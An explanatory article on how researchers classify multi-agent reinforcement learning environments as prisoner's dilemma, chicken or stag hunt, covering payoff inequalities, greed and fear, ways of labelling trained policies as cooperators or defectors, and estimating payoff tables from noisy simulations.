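# Classifying learned multi-agent environments as prisoner's dilemma, chicken or stag hunt

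## What makes a game a prisoner's dilemma, chicken or stag hunt?

In a social dilemma, each participant at least sometimes has a reason to act against the common interest, but everyone ends up worse off if they all do so. Overfishing is an example. Game theorists usually study the smallest version, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Three such games recur in the literature: the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and the stag hunt. They differ in what makes defecting attractive.

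Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning also apply these names to simulated worlds in which artificial agents move about, collect rewards and learn by trial and error. The designer of such a world specifies the rules of movement and reward, but not what an agent earns by "cooperating" or "defecting". To find out which dilemma the agents face, if any, researchers have to estimate those payoffs from play. The terms they use to do this come almost entirely from the two-by-two game.

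### Four payoffs and four inequalities

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains the best-known of the three games with a story about two robbers held in separate cells. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the confessor goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the other robber. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles with this structure at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker contributed the prisoner story and the name.

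In a symmetric game, the same rule sets both players' payoffs, so four letters cover every outcome. Each player gets R (the reward) when both cooperate and P (the punishment) when both defect. When only one defects, the defector gets T (the temptation) and the cooperator gets S (the sucker's payoff). The table below lists the row player's payoff first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
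| **Cooperate** | R, R | S, T |
| **Defect** | T, S | P, P |

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, count such a table as a social dilemma when it satisfies four conditions:

1. R > P
2. R > S
3. 2R > T + S
4. T > R (greed), or P > S (fear), or both

The first condition rules out games in which mutual defection is at least as good as mutual cooperation. In such games, players lose nothing if they all defect.

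The second condition, R > S, rules out games in which a cooperator does just as well when the partner defects. It is technically redundant because the other conditions imply it. If there is fear, R > S follows from R > P and P > S. If there is greed, it follows from T > R and the third condition.

The third condition rules out games in which two players do better by taking turns defecting than by always cooperating. In a prisoner's dilemma with R = 3, S = 0, P = 1 and T raised to 8, players who alternate, one defecting while the other cooperates, average 4 each. Steady cooperation would give them 3, so it is no longer the best the pair can do. Fatima, Jennings and Wooldridge (2024), in *Learning to Resolve Social Dilemmas*, trace the condition to Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah's 1965 work on the prisoner's dilemma, where it served to exclude this kind of tacit collusion. As the Stanford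 Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, players who randomise separately, without coordinating turns, can also beat mutual cooperation in some games that break the condition. In the example, two players who each independently cooperate three times in four average 3.25.

The fourth condition creates the conflict. Without greed or fear, a self-interested player has no reason to defect, because defecting never gives a higher payoff than cooperating, whatever the other player does.

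### The three standard games

Greed and fear are also quantities. Greed is T − R, the gain from defecting on a partner who cooperates, and fear is P − S, the gain from defecting on a partner who defects. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, a study of cooperation among organisations, states that neither word refers to an emotion.

Suppose a player thinks the other will cooperate with probability p. Defecting instead of cooperating then changes the player's expected payoff by

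p × greed + (1 − p) × fear.

So the advantage of defecting is a weighted average of the two numbers, and their signs determine what kind of problem the player has. Leibo and colleagues' versions of the standard matrices include one of each kind. The last column gives the pure equilibria, which are pairs of non-random choices from which neither player gains by switching alone.

| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) | Pure equilibria |
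|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 | one defects, the other cooperates (either way round) |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 | both cooperate; both defect |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | both defect |

Chicken takes its name from two drivers heading straight for each other. Swerving is cooperating, and keeping going is defecting. A driver does better to keep going if the other swerves (4 instead of 3), but to swerve if the other keeps going (1 instead of 0). With these payoffs, a player should defect if the other is more likely than not to cooperate. Each player does best by defecting alone, but if both defect, both get the lowest payoff.

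In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Hunting stag is cooperation, and hunting hare is defection. Each player does best by matching the other, getting 4 instead of 3 if the other hunts stag and 1 instead of 0 if the other hunts hare. The break-even point is again one half, but the direction reverses, so a player should defect if the other is more likely than not to defect. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable once the players expect them, but mutual defection gives each player only a quarter of the payoff.

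The prisoner's dilemma has both problems, because defecting earns 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Defecting therefore has the higher expected payoff at every value of p. If both players defect, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

With fear on the horizontal axis and greed on the vertical, chicken is at (−1, 1) in the upper left, the stag hunt at (1, −1) in the lower right, and the prisoner's dilemma at (1, 1) in the upper right. The lower left, with neither greed nor fear, contains no dilemmas. Leibo and colleagues plot the games they recover from simulations on these axes, which are still in use. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Weng and Lee, 2026) fixes R at 1 and P at 0 and describes each game by its greed and fear alone.

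A point's position on the map does not determine R − P, so a game can land in the prisoner's dilemma quadrant and still fail the first condition. The turn-taking condition also depends on R − P, since it requires greed minus fear to be less than R − P. This can exclude points high up or far to the left.

A game in which greed and fear are both positive has the payoff ordering of a prisoner's dilemma, even if fear is much larger than greed. Its only equilibrium is mutual defection, whereas in a stag hunt mutual cooperation is also an equilibrium. Weng and Lee let greed and fear each range from 0 to 1 and call games with more fear than greed stag-hunt-like, which can mislead readers when greed is above 0.

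The stag hunt quadrant constrains the payoffs least. Once the four conditions hold, a point in the chicken quadrant must have T > R > S > P, and a point in the prisoner's dilemma quadrant must have T > R > P > S. A point in the stag hunt quadrant (lower right) must have R > P > S, but T can be anything below R. In the usual stag hunt, T is at least as large as P. In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms first makes a hare worth the same whatever the other hunter does, so T equals P, and then allows it to be worth a little more when the other hunter is hunting the stag.

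But a table with R = 4, S = 0, T = 1 and P = 2 also passes all four conditions, even though a defector would rather meet another defector than a cooperator. *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts, 2008) excludes such cases by requiring both T and R to exceed both P and S, so that every player prefers a cooperating partner. A table estimated from simulations can have payoffs like these because nobody chose them to fit a story, so it is worth checking which definition of "stag hunt" the label uses.

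### Where the scheme comes from

Rapoport and Chammah studied the prisoner's dilemma and chicken in the 1960s. In a 2002 paper on simple learning agents, Michael Macy and Andreas Flache described both games and stag hunt in terms of greed and fear. Leibo and colleagues took their inequalities from that paper.

Whether chicken and the stag hunt count as social dilemmas depends on the definition. Van Lange, Joireman and colleagues (2013) recount in *The psychology of social dilemmas* that Robyn Dawes's 1980 definition required a dominating strategy, an option that gives a player the best payoff whatever the others do, and that everyone lose when everyone takes it. Of the three games, only the prisoner's dilemma meets this definition. In 1983 Wim Liebrand proposed a wider one, which requires that cooperation not be dominant, that both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect,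 and that each player always prefer the other not to defect. Fatima and colleagues report that, among symmetric games with no ties, the standard payoff orderings for the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and the stag hunt all meet Liebrand's definition, and no others do.

Van Lange and colleagues favor the wider definition because all three games contain a tempting action that leaves everyone worse off if everyone takes it. Much of the later literature agrees. The choice of definition affects what it means to call a simulated environment a "social dilemma", since an environment whose payoffs form a stag hunt qualifies under the wider definition but not under Dawes's.

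### Why a learned environment has no such table

Macy and Flache's agents already learned by trial and error, but the game they played was defined by a payoff table. Each agent cooperated with some probability. After every round, it became more likely to repeat its action if the payoff was above a set threshold, and less likely if the payoff was below it.

Izquierdo and colleagues analysed the prisoner's dilemma above (R = 3, S = 0, T = 4, P = 1) with a fixed threshold of 2. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3, which is above the threshold, so two players who have come to cooperate with certainty never stop. The system also has a second resting point, at which each player cooperates with probability 0.37. The same prisoner's dilemma can therefore lead to very different learned behaviour, so how agents learn to act is a separate question from which dilemma their payoffs form.

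Those agents never had to learn how to cooperate, because cooperating was a single action they could choose. In Gathering, by contrast, one of the two environments that Leibo and colleagues built, two agents move around a grid and earn 1 point for each apple they collect. A collected apple disappears and grows back after a delay. Each agent has eight actions: four steps, two rotations, standing still, and firing a beam. An agent that is hit twice is removed from the game for a while. Hitting a rival earns no points directly, but it lets the shooter collect apples without competition.

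None of the eight actions is "cooperate" or "defect". An agent that steps towards the apples might be harvesting peacefully or closing in on its rival, and a single shot might be a stray. An observer has to watch an agent over many steps to tell the difference, so Leibo and colleagues apply the labels to policies, the rules by which agents choose their actions. The labels also come in degrees, since one agent may fire constantly, another occasionally, and a third almost never. A two-by-two table can't represent these degrees because it gives each player only two choices.

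Agents also need skill to carry out a choice. An agent in Gathering that would benefit from removing its rival must still learn to aim at a moving target. In Wolfpack, the other environment, two wolves hunt a prey, and a capture earns a larger reward when both are nearby. Leibo and colleagues saw wolves learn to cooperate in two ways. Some found each other first and then hunted together, while others found the prey first and waited for their partner. Agents learn whether to cooperate and how to do it at the same time, and one of the two options may be much harder to learn than the other.

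The choices in such a world are not quite simultaneous either, because an agent can see what the other is starting to do and respond, though it sees only part of the world.

### Markov games, policies and returns

Formally, such an environment is a Markov game, a game played over many steps in which the state of the world changes with everyone's actions. It specifies the possible states, what each player sees in each state, the actions open to each player, the probability of each next state given the current state and the players' actions, and each player's reward at each step. The two-by-two game is the special case with a single state that both players see fully.

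A policy takes in what the agent observes and gives a probability for each available action. In Gathering and Wolfpack the observation is a coloured image of the part of the grid around and ahead of the agent, and the policy comes from a trained neural network. An episode, one complete run of the game, lasts 1,000 steps.

The return is the total reward an agent collects over an episode. Researchers often discount it, which means that a reward t steps ahead counts only γ^t as much as one received now, for some number γ between 0 and 1. The expected return of player i from a starting state is then

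V_i = E[ r_i(0) + γ r_i(1) + γ² r_i(2) + … ],

where r_i(t) is the player's reward at step t and E stands for the average over chance events in the world and in the policies. Leibo and colleagues use γ = 0.99 by default, so an apple 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an apple now. A return belongs to a pair of policies, never to one alone, because what an agent collects depends on whom it meets. That is what allows returns to stand in for R, P, S and T.

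If the payoff table of a Markov game had a row and a column for every possible policy, it would be unmanageably large, and nothing in it would show which policies count as cooperation or defection.

### Independent learning

The agents in these experiments learn their policies by reinforcement learning. In Leibo and colleagues' version, each agent has a neural network that estimates, from the current observation, how much discounted reward will follow each of the eight actions. After each experience, the learning rule moves the estimate slightly towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The agent takes either a random action or the one with the highest estimate, and the share of random actions falls from 100% at the start of training to 10%.

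Each agent learns independently from its own experience and treats the other agent as part of the environment. It does not model the other as a learner or reason about how its own actions will change the other's future behavior. Because both agents are learning, the environment each one faces keeps changing, which researchers call non-stationarity. Behavior that earned high rewards when the other agent was still unskilled may earn low rewards later.

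Training two agents together in this way produces one pair of policies and one pair of returns. If both agents have become aggressive, those returns at best estimate P, and R, S and T remain unobserved. To estimate the other payoffs, researchers have to match cooperative and uncooperative policies from different training runs against each other. When the resulting returns satisfy the four inequalities, Leibo and colleagues call the game, together with its two sets of policies, a sequential social dilemma. For larger groups, a pair of payoff curves called a Schelling diagram replaces the two-by-two table. For both the table and the diagram, someone has to decide beforehand which policies count as cooperative.

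## How is a trained policy labelled a cooperator or a defector?

Researchers can label a trained policy a cooperator or a defector by measuring what it does, choosing the environment in which it learns, removing an ability or changing its reward. If the agent is a language model, they can also tell it which role to play. The choice of method matters because R, P, S and T are average returns over the policies given each label.

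### Thresholds on measured conduct

Leibo and colleagues' formal definition starts from a social behaviour metric, a measured feature of conduct such as how often an agent fires at its rival. Write α(π) for the aggressiveness of policy π. The researcher picks two cut-offs, α_c and α_d, and sorts the policies:

- π is a cooperator if α(π) < α_c
- π is a defector if α(π) > α_d

When α_c is lower than α_d, policies between the two cut-offs get no label and drop out of the analysis. For example, if α_c is 0.02 shots per step and α_d is 0.10, a policy that fires 0.01 times per step is a cooperator, one that fires 0.2 times is a defector, and one that fires 0.05 times is neither.

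"Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas" divides an agent's shots in Gathering, its apple-collecting game, by the time during which both agents were in play. This corrects for the time an agent has no one to shoot at because its rival is out of the game. An agent that fires 20 times in a 1,000-step episode has a rate of 0.02 over the whole episode. If its rival was out for 800 of those steps, the corrected rate is 0.1. For Wolfpack, the hunting game, the metric is two minus the average number of wolves at a capture, so it runs from 0 (always together) to 1 (always alone).

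Both metrics can be misleading. The Gathering count includes shots that miss. The Wolfpack number depends on the partner as well as on the policy, since the partner may never join a wolf that waits for it. It may also depend on the capture radius, the distance within which a second wolf shares the reward. Leibo and colleagues found more wolves per capture when the radius was larger. But a larger radius can turn a solo capture into a joint one without either wolf moving differently, so some of that increase may come from how captures are counted.

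*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a set of test environments for language models, provides a clearer example. In its OpenCleanup environment, five agents share a river that fills with waste, and apples grow only while the river is clean enough. Agents score by eating apples, and cleaning earns nothing directly. They must turn dark waste mid-coloured and then light before anyone can clear it, and each step needs a different tool. Guo and colleagues measure an agent's contribution by the number of waste cells it clears.

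In one trial, five copies of the model GPT-6-Sol played together, and the log of what one of them saw contains these figures for three of its teammates:

| Agent | Work seen | Cells cleared |
|---|---|---|
| C | turned 4 dark cells mid-coloured | 0 |
| D | cleared 12 light cells | 12 |
| E | turned 11 mid-coloured cells light | 0 |

A threshold on cells cleared would classify D as a cooperator and C and E as defectors, even though D could only clear cells that were already light. Guo and colleagues face a similar problem with whole teams. When fewer agents clean, the others may be free-riding or the team may have divided up the work, so Guo and colleagues also check whether total cleaning falls.

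### Training in peaceful and hostile worlds

Leibo and colleagues sorted policies for their payoff tables by the environment each policy had learned in. Two settings in Gathering affect how agents learn to behave: how long an apple takes to grow back, and how long an agent stays out of the game after being hit. After 40 million training steps, agents trained with scarce apples or long removals fired more often than agents trained with plentiful apples or short removals.

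The researchers took their defectors from worlds with scarce apples and long removals, and their cooperators from worlds with plentiful apples and short removals. In Wolfpack, the defectors came from worlds with a small capture radius and a small bonus for hunting together, and the cooperators from worlds where both were large. The researchers then matched the policies against each other at each setting they wanted to classify.

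One advantage of this method is that nobody scripts the agents' behaviour. Each agent learns by pursuing its own reward, and the aggressive ones learn that removing a rival increases it. The beam-use measurements also support the sorting on average, since the differences between worlds appeared early in training and mostly lasted.

An average firing rate doesn't guarantee that each policy fits its label. An agent trained where apples are scarce may also have become better at finding them. If it then meets a peaceful agent trained where apples are plentiful, and the test world has few apples, this skill gives it an advantage unrelated to defecting. The peaceful policy may also behave differently when it first sees a nearly bare map. Measuring the firing rate again in the test world would show whether the label still fits.

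Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018) object in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* that, to train cooperators this way, the researcher must know beforehand which settings produce cooperation and be able to change the game's code.

### Adding or removing an ability

A more direct approach is to make one kind of conduct impossible. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) did this with the commons game in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*. Agents collect apples, which grow back faster when more apples remain nearby and never grow back in a patch that the agents have emptied. A "tagging" beam removes any agent it hits from the game for 25 steps. The researchers let only some agents use the beam, then compared the returns of those who could tag with the returns of those who could not.

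This guarantees that non-taggers never tag, but it doesn't make the others tag. In a run where every agent had the beam, the agents got no benefit from it at first and quickly learned not to use it. That peaceful phase lasted about 900 episodes. One of Perolat and colleagues' comparisons between taggers and non-taggers dates from episode 500, when the taggers may have been tagging very little.

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, created cooperators and defectors by restricting what some agents could do in two five-player games. In Cleanup, the river game that OpenCleanup later extended with hidden tools, they created defectors by removing some agents' ability to clean. In Harvest, a relative of the commons game, they created cooperators by preventing some agents from gathering apples where few remained. An empty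 spot in Harvest regrows an apple with probability 0.05 per step if at least three apples are close by, 0.02 with two, 0.005 with one and zero with none, so picking from a thin patch harms regrowth far more than picking from a dense one.

The restriction applies to the defectors in Cleanup and the cooperators in Harvest, and in each case it can distort what the label is supposed to measure. A Cleanup episode begins with too much waste for apples to grow, so five agents that can't clean will never eat one, whatever they learn. A selfish agent that could clean might remove some of the waste to get apples if nobody else would. In Harvest, a restricted agent has to leave the apples in a thin patch even in the last few steps of the episode, when too little time remains for anyone to benefit.

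### Changing the reward during training

Hughes and colleagues created defectors in Cleanup by removing their ability to clean. The agents that could still clean had no selfish reason to clean when others were cleaning, so they added a small group reward to encourage these agents to cooperate.

A group reward is imprecise because it rewards an agent for apples that others made possible, so an agent trained on one may still contribute little. Hughes and colleagues warn that simply training agents on the group's total reward works poorly, partly because of the lazy agent problem, and that such spurious rewards get worse as groups grow.

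Rewarding the behaviour itself gives more control. In *Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents*, Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues (2021) studied how agents choose partners in a boat race where six players must cross a river in pairs to reach apples. At each step in the boat, a player can "paddle" or "flail". If both paddle, the boat moves one cell every three steps. If either flails, the boat has only a 10% chance of moving a cell, and a partner who is paddling loses 0.5 points.

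To get the two kinds of policy, the researchers gave each agent a preferred way of rowing, adding +5 to its training reward for using it and −5 for using the other. They then confirmed that paddlers overwhelmingly paddled and flailers flailed. The returns used in a payoff comparison have to exclude this bonus, because otherwise the comparison would partly reflect the bonus.

The bonus also makes an agent row the same way whatever its partner does. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues later trained agents that had no preferred way of rowing. These agents mostly paddled too, but when they shared a boat with a flailer they flailed or stopped rowing. A paddler trained with the bonus keeps paddling and incurring the penalty. Its return against a flailer therefore measures what an unconditional cooperator loses, which may be more than a cooperator that adapts to its partner would lose.

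Wang and colleagues wanted policies across the whole range from selfish to cooperative. They train agent i on the reward

r′_i = r_i + att_ij × r_j,

where r_i is its own reward, r_j is the other agent's, and att_ij is a number from 0 to 1 that they call its attitude. At 0 the agent cares only about its own apples. At 0.5, an apple for the other agent counts for half as much as one of its own, and at 1 the two count equally. Higher values should produce more cooperative policies.

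Training a separate network for every degree of cooperation would be expensive, so Wang and colleagues train one cooperative policy π^c and one defecting policy π^d and blend them:

π^w = w × π^c + (1 − w) × π^d.

The weight w, between 0 and 1, is the blend's "cooperation degree". Wang and colleagues use it only to rank policies. A policy with w = 0.6 should be more cooperative than one with w = 0.3, but not necessarily twice as cooperative. They define the empirical payoff matrix for any two policies where one is more cooperative than the other, so they don't need an absolute cut-off between cooperators and defectors.

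The blend mixes the probabilities of single actions, so its return can be low for reasons that have little to do with how cooperative it is. Suppose that in some position the cooperative policy almost always steps left towards an apple, while the defecting policy almost always turns right to aim at its rival. The even blend does each about half the time, and may switch between them so often that it neither eats nor hits anything.

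### Telling a language model which role to play

Guo and colleagues' agents are language models that receive a written description of the game and choose an action at every step. To compare cooperators with defectors, the researchers had GPT-6-Luna play all five agents and added one paragraph to each agent's instructions.

The cooperator's paragraph describes an agent that cares more about the group's total than its own score. It is willing to give up some of its own apples, and to spend time on work that helps everyone, if this lets the others eat more. The defector's paragraph describes an agent that cares only about its own score and wants to eat as many apples as it can. In OpenHarvest, the companion game of shared orchards, the roles are the same but refer to points instead of apples.

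The rest of the instructions are identical, and the game rewards each agent individually, whatever its role. Agents don't know each other's roles. Guo and colleagues ran every mix from zero to five cooperators, with three episodes per mix and five trials of up to 400 steps per episode. Each agent kept its role for the whole episode.

The defector's instructions in OpenCleanup don't forbid cleaning, and all agents read that cleaning helps everyone and that apples grow only while the river is clean enough. A defector surrounded by other defectors can therefore decide to clean out of self-interest. Mutual defection in OpenCleanup thus involves five selfish agents with a full set of options, so its payoff isn't directly comparable to the one in Hughes and colleagues' closely related Cleanup, where all five defectors are unable to clean.

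The method's weakness is that an agent prompted with a motive may not act on it. Guo and colleagues' other experiments, in which agents had no assigned role, show how far an agent's actions can diverge from its stated intentions. One agent, played by the model GLM-5.3-Flash, ended a trial with a plan to pick up two tools and quickly clear a belt of waste, but it cleared no waste in the next trial.

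An agent's restraint can also depend on its circumstances. In a mixed team, Claude Opus 5.5 stopped leaving apples to regrow once it saw the other models strip the patches, although it had shown more restraint among copies of itself. A prompted cooperator might do the same. To establish that agents in the two roles behave differently, researchers would need to count cleaning or restrained harvesting by role, as Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues did when they checked how their agents rowed.

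### Unskilled, handicapped or unprepared

Even when every policy behaves as its label suggests, a low return can have causes that have nothing to do with cooperating or defecting.

Lack of skill is one source of error in the estimated payoffs. In Gathering, a defector with poor aim gains little from attacking a cooperator, so T comes out too low. It also does the cooperator little harm, so S comes out too high. Both errors make defecting look less attractive than it would be for a competent agent, and they could hide a dilemma.

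In OpenCleanup, cleaning takes skill. Teams of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, cleared their first cell only around step 324 of the first 400-step trial, but around step 63 on average in later trials. They also cleaned more as the trials went on, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the agents learning to use the tools rather than to growing cooperation.

An agent that tries to clean and fails can then become a free-rider. One GPT-6-Sol agent fired eight shots at the waste without clearing any, noted that three others were making progress, and decided to leave most of the cleaning to them. An observer who counted only cleared cells would have labelled it a free-rider from the start, even while it was still trying to clean.

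Another cause is a handicap that the researcher imposed. An agent that lacks an ability may earn a different amount from one that has it and chooses not to use it, and the other agents' returns can differ too. In one of Perolat and colleagues' experiments, only one of twelve agents could tag, and it earned more than the rest. Its return partly reflects the fact that no other agent could tag it. To separate the benefit of tagging from the benefit of immunity, researchers could give all agents the tagging beam and train some of them not to use it.

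An agent may also do badly because it never met such partners in training. The peaceful Gathering policies come from worlds where agents rarely shot at one another, so they have had little practice at dodging. Dodging appears to be learned. Leibo and colleagues found that agents became less aggressive when they could store more past experience, and they attribute this to extra experience improving dodging more than aiming. An inexperienced cooperator that meets its first real attacker may therefore earn less than a practised one would. S is then too low, and fear (P − S) looks larger than it would between agents that had met both kinds of partner. Training the peaceful agents alongside aggressive ones, with the peaceful agents' own beams switched off, would give them that practice but would bring back the problem of the handicap.

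### Is "defector" a moral word?

In ordinary speech, a defector is someone who lets others down. The word fits Gathering fairly well, since the defector attacks a rival to have the apples to itself, but it fits the commons game much less well.

Perolat and colleagues tracked groups of agents there that could all tag. At first the agents moved at random and apples stayed plentiful. After about 900 episodes they harvested so well that they stripped the map. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples per episode as when they had acted at random. The harvest began to recover around episode 1,500, as the agents started tagging one another over the few apples left. Each hit removed a harvester for 25 steps, giving the apples time to regrow. Conflict kept spreading, but the total harvest rose slightly above its original level. In a parallel experiment without tagging, the agents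 used the apples much less sustainably.

In the experiment with a single tagger, the tagger drove the other eleven agents out of one part of the map and generally kept the apples there healthy, while the others depleted the apples elsewhere. A metric based on shots fired would label the tagger a defector, but one based on sustainable harvesting would probably label it the only cooperator. Perolat and colleagues avoid choosing between these labels by calling the groups L and R, for left and right, following the economist Thomas Schelling. They use the same letters to compare fast agents with slow ones and agents with large and small neural networks, where neither group is obviously cooperative.

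The labels can also be purely structural, so that a defector is whichever policy plays the defector's part in the payoff inequalities. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues come close to this. They call their agents paddlers and flailers at first, and call them cooperators and defectors only after comparing the returns and finding the pattern of a stag hunt.

Naming the groups after their payoffs are known avoids a moral judgement but weakens the test. With two groups of policies, a researcher can always call the group that does better among its own kind "cooperators". Unless the groups tie, this guarantees R > P, and only the other conditions can fail. If the labels are based on how the policies behave, R > P can fail too.

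Even the structural meaning is hard to apply in the commons game. Late in training, the average return across all agents was highest when seven were non-taggers and the rest were taggers. It was lower both when everyone tagged and when nobody did, so neither policy would be the best one for the whole group to adopt.

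## How is the dilemma between two agents read from simulated payoffs?

Once researchers have labeled one set of policies as cooperating and another as defecting, they can estimate R, P, S and T by having the policies play each other and averaging the returns. The four averages form an empirical payoff matrix for the game two players would face if each had to pick one kind of policy before the episode and stick to it.

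The approach comes from empirical game-theoretic analysis, in which researchers simulate a game too complicated to write down and build a payoff table from the results. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) traces it to work on supply chains and automated bidding in the early 2000s.

### The definition

Leibo and colleagues define a sequential social dilemma as a Markov game together with a set of cooperating policies and a set of defecting policies. No policy can be in both sets. Take a cooperating policy C and a defecting policy D, and start the game in state s. If V(X, Y; s) is the expected discounted return of a player who follows X while the other follows Y, the payoffs are

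- R(s) = V(C, C; s)
- P(s) = V(D, D; s)
- S(s) = V(C, D; s)
- T(s) = V(D, C; s)

The definition assumes that these four values are the same for both players. The game is a sequential social dilemma if there are states from which the values satisfy the social dilemma inequalities.

This requirement is weak because only some states and some policies need to meet it. In Gathering, attacking might benefit an agent when its rival is already in the line of fire, but not when only five steps remain. Calling Gathering a social dilemma is therefore a claim about particular policies and starting states. A game that fails the test may still contain a dilemma, since other policies might have passed.

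Experiments usually test only whether the average returns from the game's normal starting positions satisfy the inequalities. Averages over many policies can satisfy them even if no single pair of policies does, for instance when the greed inequality (T > R) holds for one pair and R > P holds for another.

### From training to a point on the plane

Leibo and colleagues' procedure has eight steps:

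1. Train agents under conditions that should produce different behaviour.
2. Label the trained policies as cooperators or defectors, and set aside any that fit neither label.
3. Sample a cooperator and a defector for each of the two seats. This gives four possible pairings.
4. Play an episode with each pairing, in the version of the game to be classified.
5. Credit the returns to the right cells. When two cooperators meet, their returns count towards R, and when two defectors meet, towards P. In a mixed pairing, the cooperator's return counts towards S and the defector's towards T.
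6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the four averages settle.
7. Test the inequalities.
8. Calculate fear (P − S) and greed (T − R), and plot the game on the plane.

*Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (Yasir, Howes and colleagues, 2024) applies this procedure to a stag hunt on a five-by-five grid with two agents, a stag and two plants. If the agents reach the stag together, each gains 25 points. An agent that reaches the stag alone loses 1 point, and an agent that reaches a plant gains 2. The episode ends once both agents have received a reward.

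In three versions of the game, all with a randomly moving stag, ordinary training produced agents that almost always foraged for plants, and these served as the defectors. To get cooperators, the researchers first trained agents with worthless plants and a penalty of 0.5 points per step, then restored the original rewards and trained them for just as long again. Each cell of the table shows the first agent's payoff, averaged over 5,000 episodes.

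| Agents' start | Stag's start | R | S | T | P | Greed | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fixed | 15.29 | 0.49 | 2.02 | 1.98 | −13.27 | 1.49 |
| Random | Fixed | 10.76 | 0.45 | 1.95 | 1.93 | −8.81 | 1.48 |
| Random | Random | 8.38 | 0.42 | 1.96 | 1.95 | −6.42 | 1.53 |

All three are stag hunts, with fear but no greed. Their simulated payoffs are far from the rewards in the game's rules. Those rewards would give R = 25, S = −1 and T = P = 2, and so a greed of −23 and a fear of 3. The trained cooperators caught the stag together much less reliably than R = 25 would require. A cooperator paired with a defector averaged more than −1, so it must sometimes have got a plant or a shared stag.

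The two agents' payoffs differ somewhat. In the version with fixed starts, S is 0.49 for the first agent and 0.24 for the second. If those episodes ended only in −1 or 2 points, the standard error of each average would be about 0.02, so chance variation between episodes is unlikely to explain the difference. The two agents' networks probably played differently. Yasir and colleagues also require T to be at least as large as P in a stag hunt. The second agent's payoffs in this version meet the four general conditions but narrowly miss this one, with T at 1.88 and P at 1.99.

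In some games the seats differ by design, for example because one agent has better access to resources. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests the inequalities separately for each agent, and requires both agents to have greed or both to have fear. If one agent had only greed and the other only fear, averaging payoffs across seats could produce a prisoner's dilemma that neither agent faces.

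### Games that fail the test

Many Markov games contain no dilemma, and the procedure can detect this. Leibo and colleagues include in their plots games that fail the first condition, R > P, or that have neither greed nor fear, and mark them as non-dilemmas.

If R comes out below P, the first thing worth checking is whether the cooperators are simply less skilled. If they aren't, the game is not a social dilemma for these policies, even if its point lies in the prisoner's dilemma quadrant. To see why, suppose the labels "cooperation" and "defection" are swapped. The new greed is then minus the old fear, and the new fear is minus the old greed. So if greed and fear were both positive, both are now negative, and the policy formerly labelled "defection" is better for each player and for the pair.

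A game with R above P but neither greed nor fear also belongs in the results, as a non-dilemma. Leaving out non-dilemmas would make dilemmas look more common across the tested settings than they are.

### When noise hides the type

Returns vary from episode to episode, so each average has a margin of error. Suppose a researcher plays 100 episodes per cell and the returns in each cell have a standard deviation of 10. The standard error of each average is then

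10 / √100 = 1.

Greed and fear are each a difference between two averages. If the cells are independent, the standard error of a difference is

√(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.4.

Now suppose the estimates are 5 for greed and 1 for fear, and the game clearly meets the other conditions. The 95% confidence intervals are about 2.2 to 7.8 for greed and −1.8 to 3.8 for fear. Greed is positive, but fear could be positive or negative, so the researcher can't tell whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma or chicken.

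Running more episodes reduces the standard errors, but slowly. Reducing the standard error of fear to 0.5 would take 800 episodes per cell. The turn-taking condition is even harder to test because 2R − T − S combines three averages and counts R twice, so its standard error is about 2.4 with 100 episodes per cell.

Researchers can report this uncertainty with the bootstrap, which Wellman and colleagues describe for simulated games in general. The researcher randomly draws episodes from each cell, with replacement, up to the original sample size, then recalculates the table. Repeating this many times shows how often each dilemma type comes up. In the example above, about three quarters of the resampled tables would be prisoner's dilemmas and the rest chicken, which a single point on the plane does not show.

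Wellman and colleagues also show how easily small samples mislead. They generated 100 random auction games and looked for equilibria in each, using 100 to 1,000 simulations for every combination of strategies. With 100 simulations, they found many equilibria that disappeared in a sample of 10,000.

Researchers can also reduce the noise without playing more episodes. *Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of Simulation-Based Games* (2022) points out that they can reuse one draw of the random conditions for every combination of strategies. In Wolfpack, for example, they could use the same starting positions in all four cells. A lucky start would then raise returns in several cells at once, and much of the luck would cancel out when the researcher subtracts one cell from another. If the returns in two cells had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of fear in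 the example would fall from 1.4 to 1.

Variation between training runs remains. Li and Wellman (2024), in *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, note that the same training method can produce very different strategies when only the random seed changes. In a negotiation game, for example, agents from different runs may settle on different conventions for making offers. Li and Wellman trained agents with ten seeds per learning method and played 20,000 simulations for each pair of policies. They bootstrapped over the seeds so that their margins of error reflected differences between training runs.

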